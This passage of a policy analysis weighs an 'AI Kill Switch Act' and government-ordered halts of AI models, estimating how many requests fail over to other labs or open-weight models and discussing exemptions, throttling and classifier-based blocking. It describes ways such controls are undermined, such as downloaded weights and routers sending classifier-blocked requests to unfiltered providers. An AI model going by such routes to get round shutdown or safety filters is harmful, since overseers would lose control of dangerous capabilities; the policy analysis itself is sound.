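If only the largest lab stops, 32 of its 40 requests move and 92 of the original 100 still get an answer. If all three labs stop, 72 of their 90 requests move to the open-weight model and 82 of the original 100 still get an answer. Fewer would probably get one at first, since the model's hosts would suddenly face more than eight times their usual load. Stopping the American hosts and delisting the model on routers would reduce the number much further.

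No order in the table deletes copies on customers' own machines. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Organizations may not be ready to stop their own agents either. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals that ITPro cites, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

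A government could still make the capability less convenient to use. People would need suitable hardware or a foreign supplier, and many casual users would give up. But a skilled group that had already downloaded the weights would lose very little.

### What a wider halt would cost

A halt that covers more companies leaves everyone else with fewer backups. Liccardo and his colleagues told Lutnick that businesses, public agencies and researchers rely on advanced AI, and listed healthcare, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity among the affected fields. Losing the two models during the June suspension also weakened US allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

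CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a required shutdown mechanism would be a weakness in banking, power and water systems that use AI agents, because attackers would try to trigger it. The article compares the mechanism to a 1990s encryption chip that had built-in government access and a serious flaw. But labs can already switch off their models, as Anthropic did in June, so the bill wouldn't create that ability from nothing. The article's point about dependence seems stronger. If many essential services use the same few models, even a legitimate shutdown could disrupt them all at once.

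One reply is to exempt the services that matter most. The June exemption for Mythos 5 covered approved organizations, including their foreign employees, but it took two weeks, and most small hospitals were presumably not on the list. A government could prepare the list in advance. A lab would still have to recognize an exempt customer's requests, which is difficult if they arrive through a router's shared account, so the customer might need its own key at each lab.

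If only one lab exempted a hospital from the halt, the hospital would also have no backup. If each provider is down 1% of the time, as in the earlier example, the hospital would expect about five hours without AI in a three-week halt. With two providers that fail independently, it would expect about three minutes. When a halt covers several labs, essential services therefore need exemptions from at least two of them.

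The Kill Switch Act lists measures for regulators to consider before a full shutdown, including slowing a model and reducing its computing. If only one lab does this, failover can undermine it by sending requests over the new limit to another provider. That would help a hospital, but it would also help someone trying to find software flaws. To limit the capability across providers, all the labs would have to reduce access together.

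Labs could also halt only the dangerous function, much as Anthropic did with the new classifier it added to Fable 5. The router Vercel advised customers, in its announcement of the model's return, to set up fallback models for requests that the classifiers block, as Zheng wrote. Those fallbacks may come from labs without the same filter, so the labs would have to agree on what to block. They would also have to decide how many legitimate security teams they are willing to turn away, because people who repair software flaws have to find them first.
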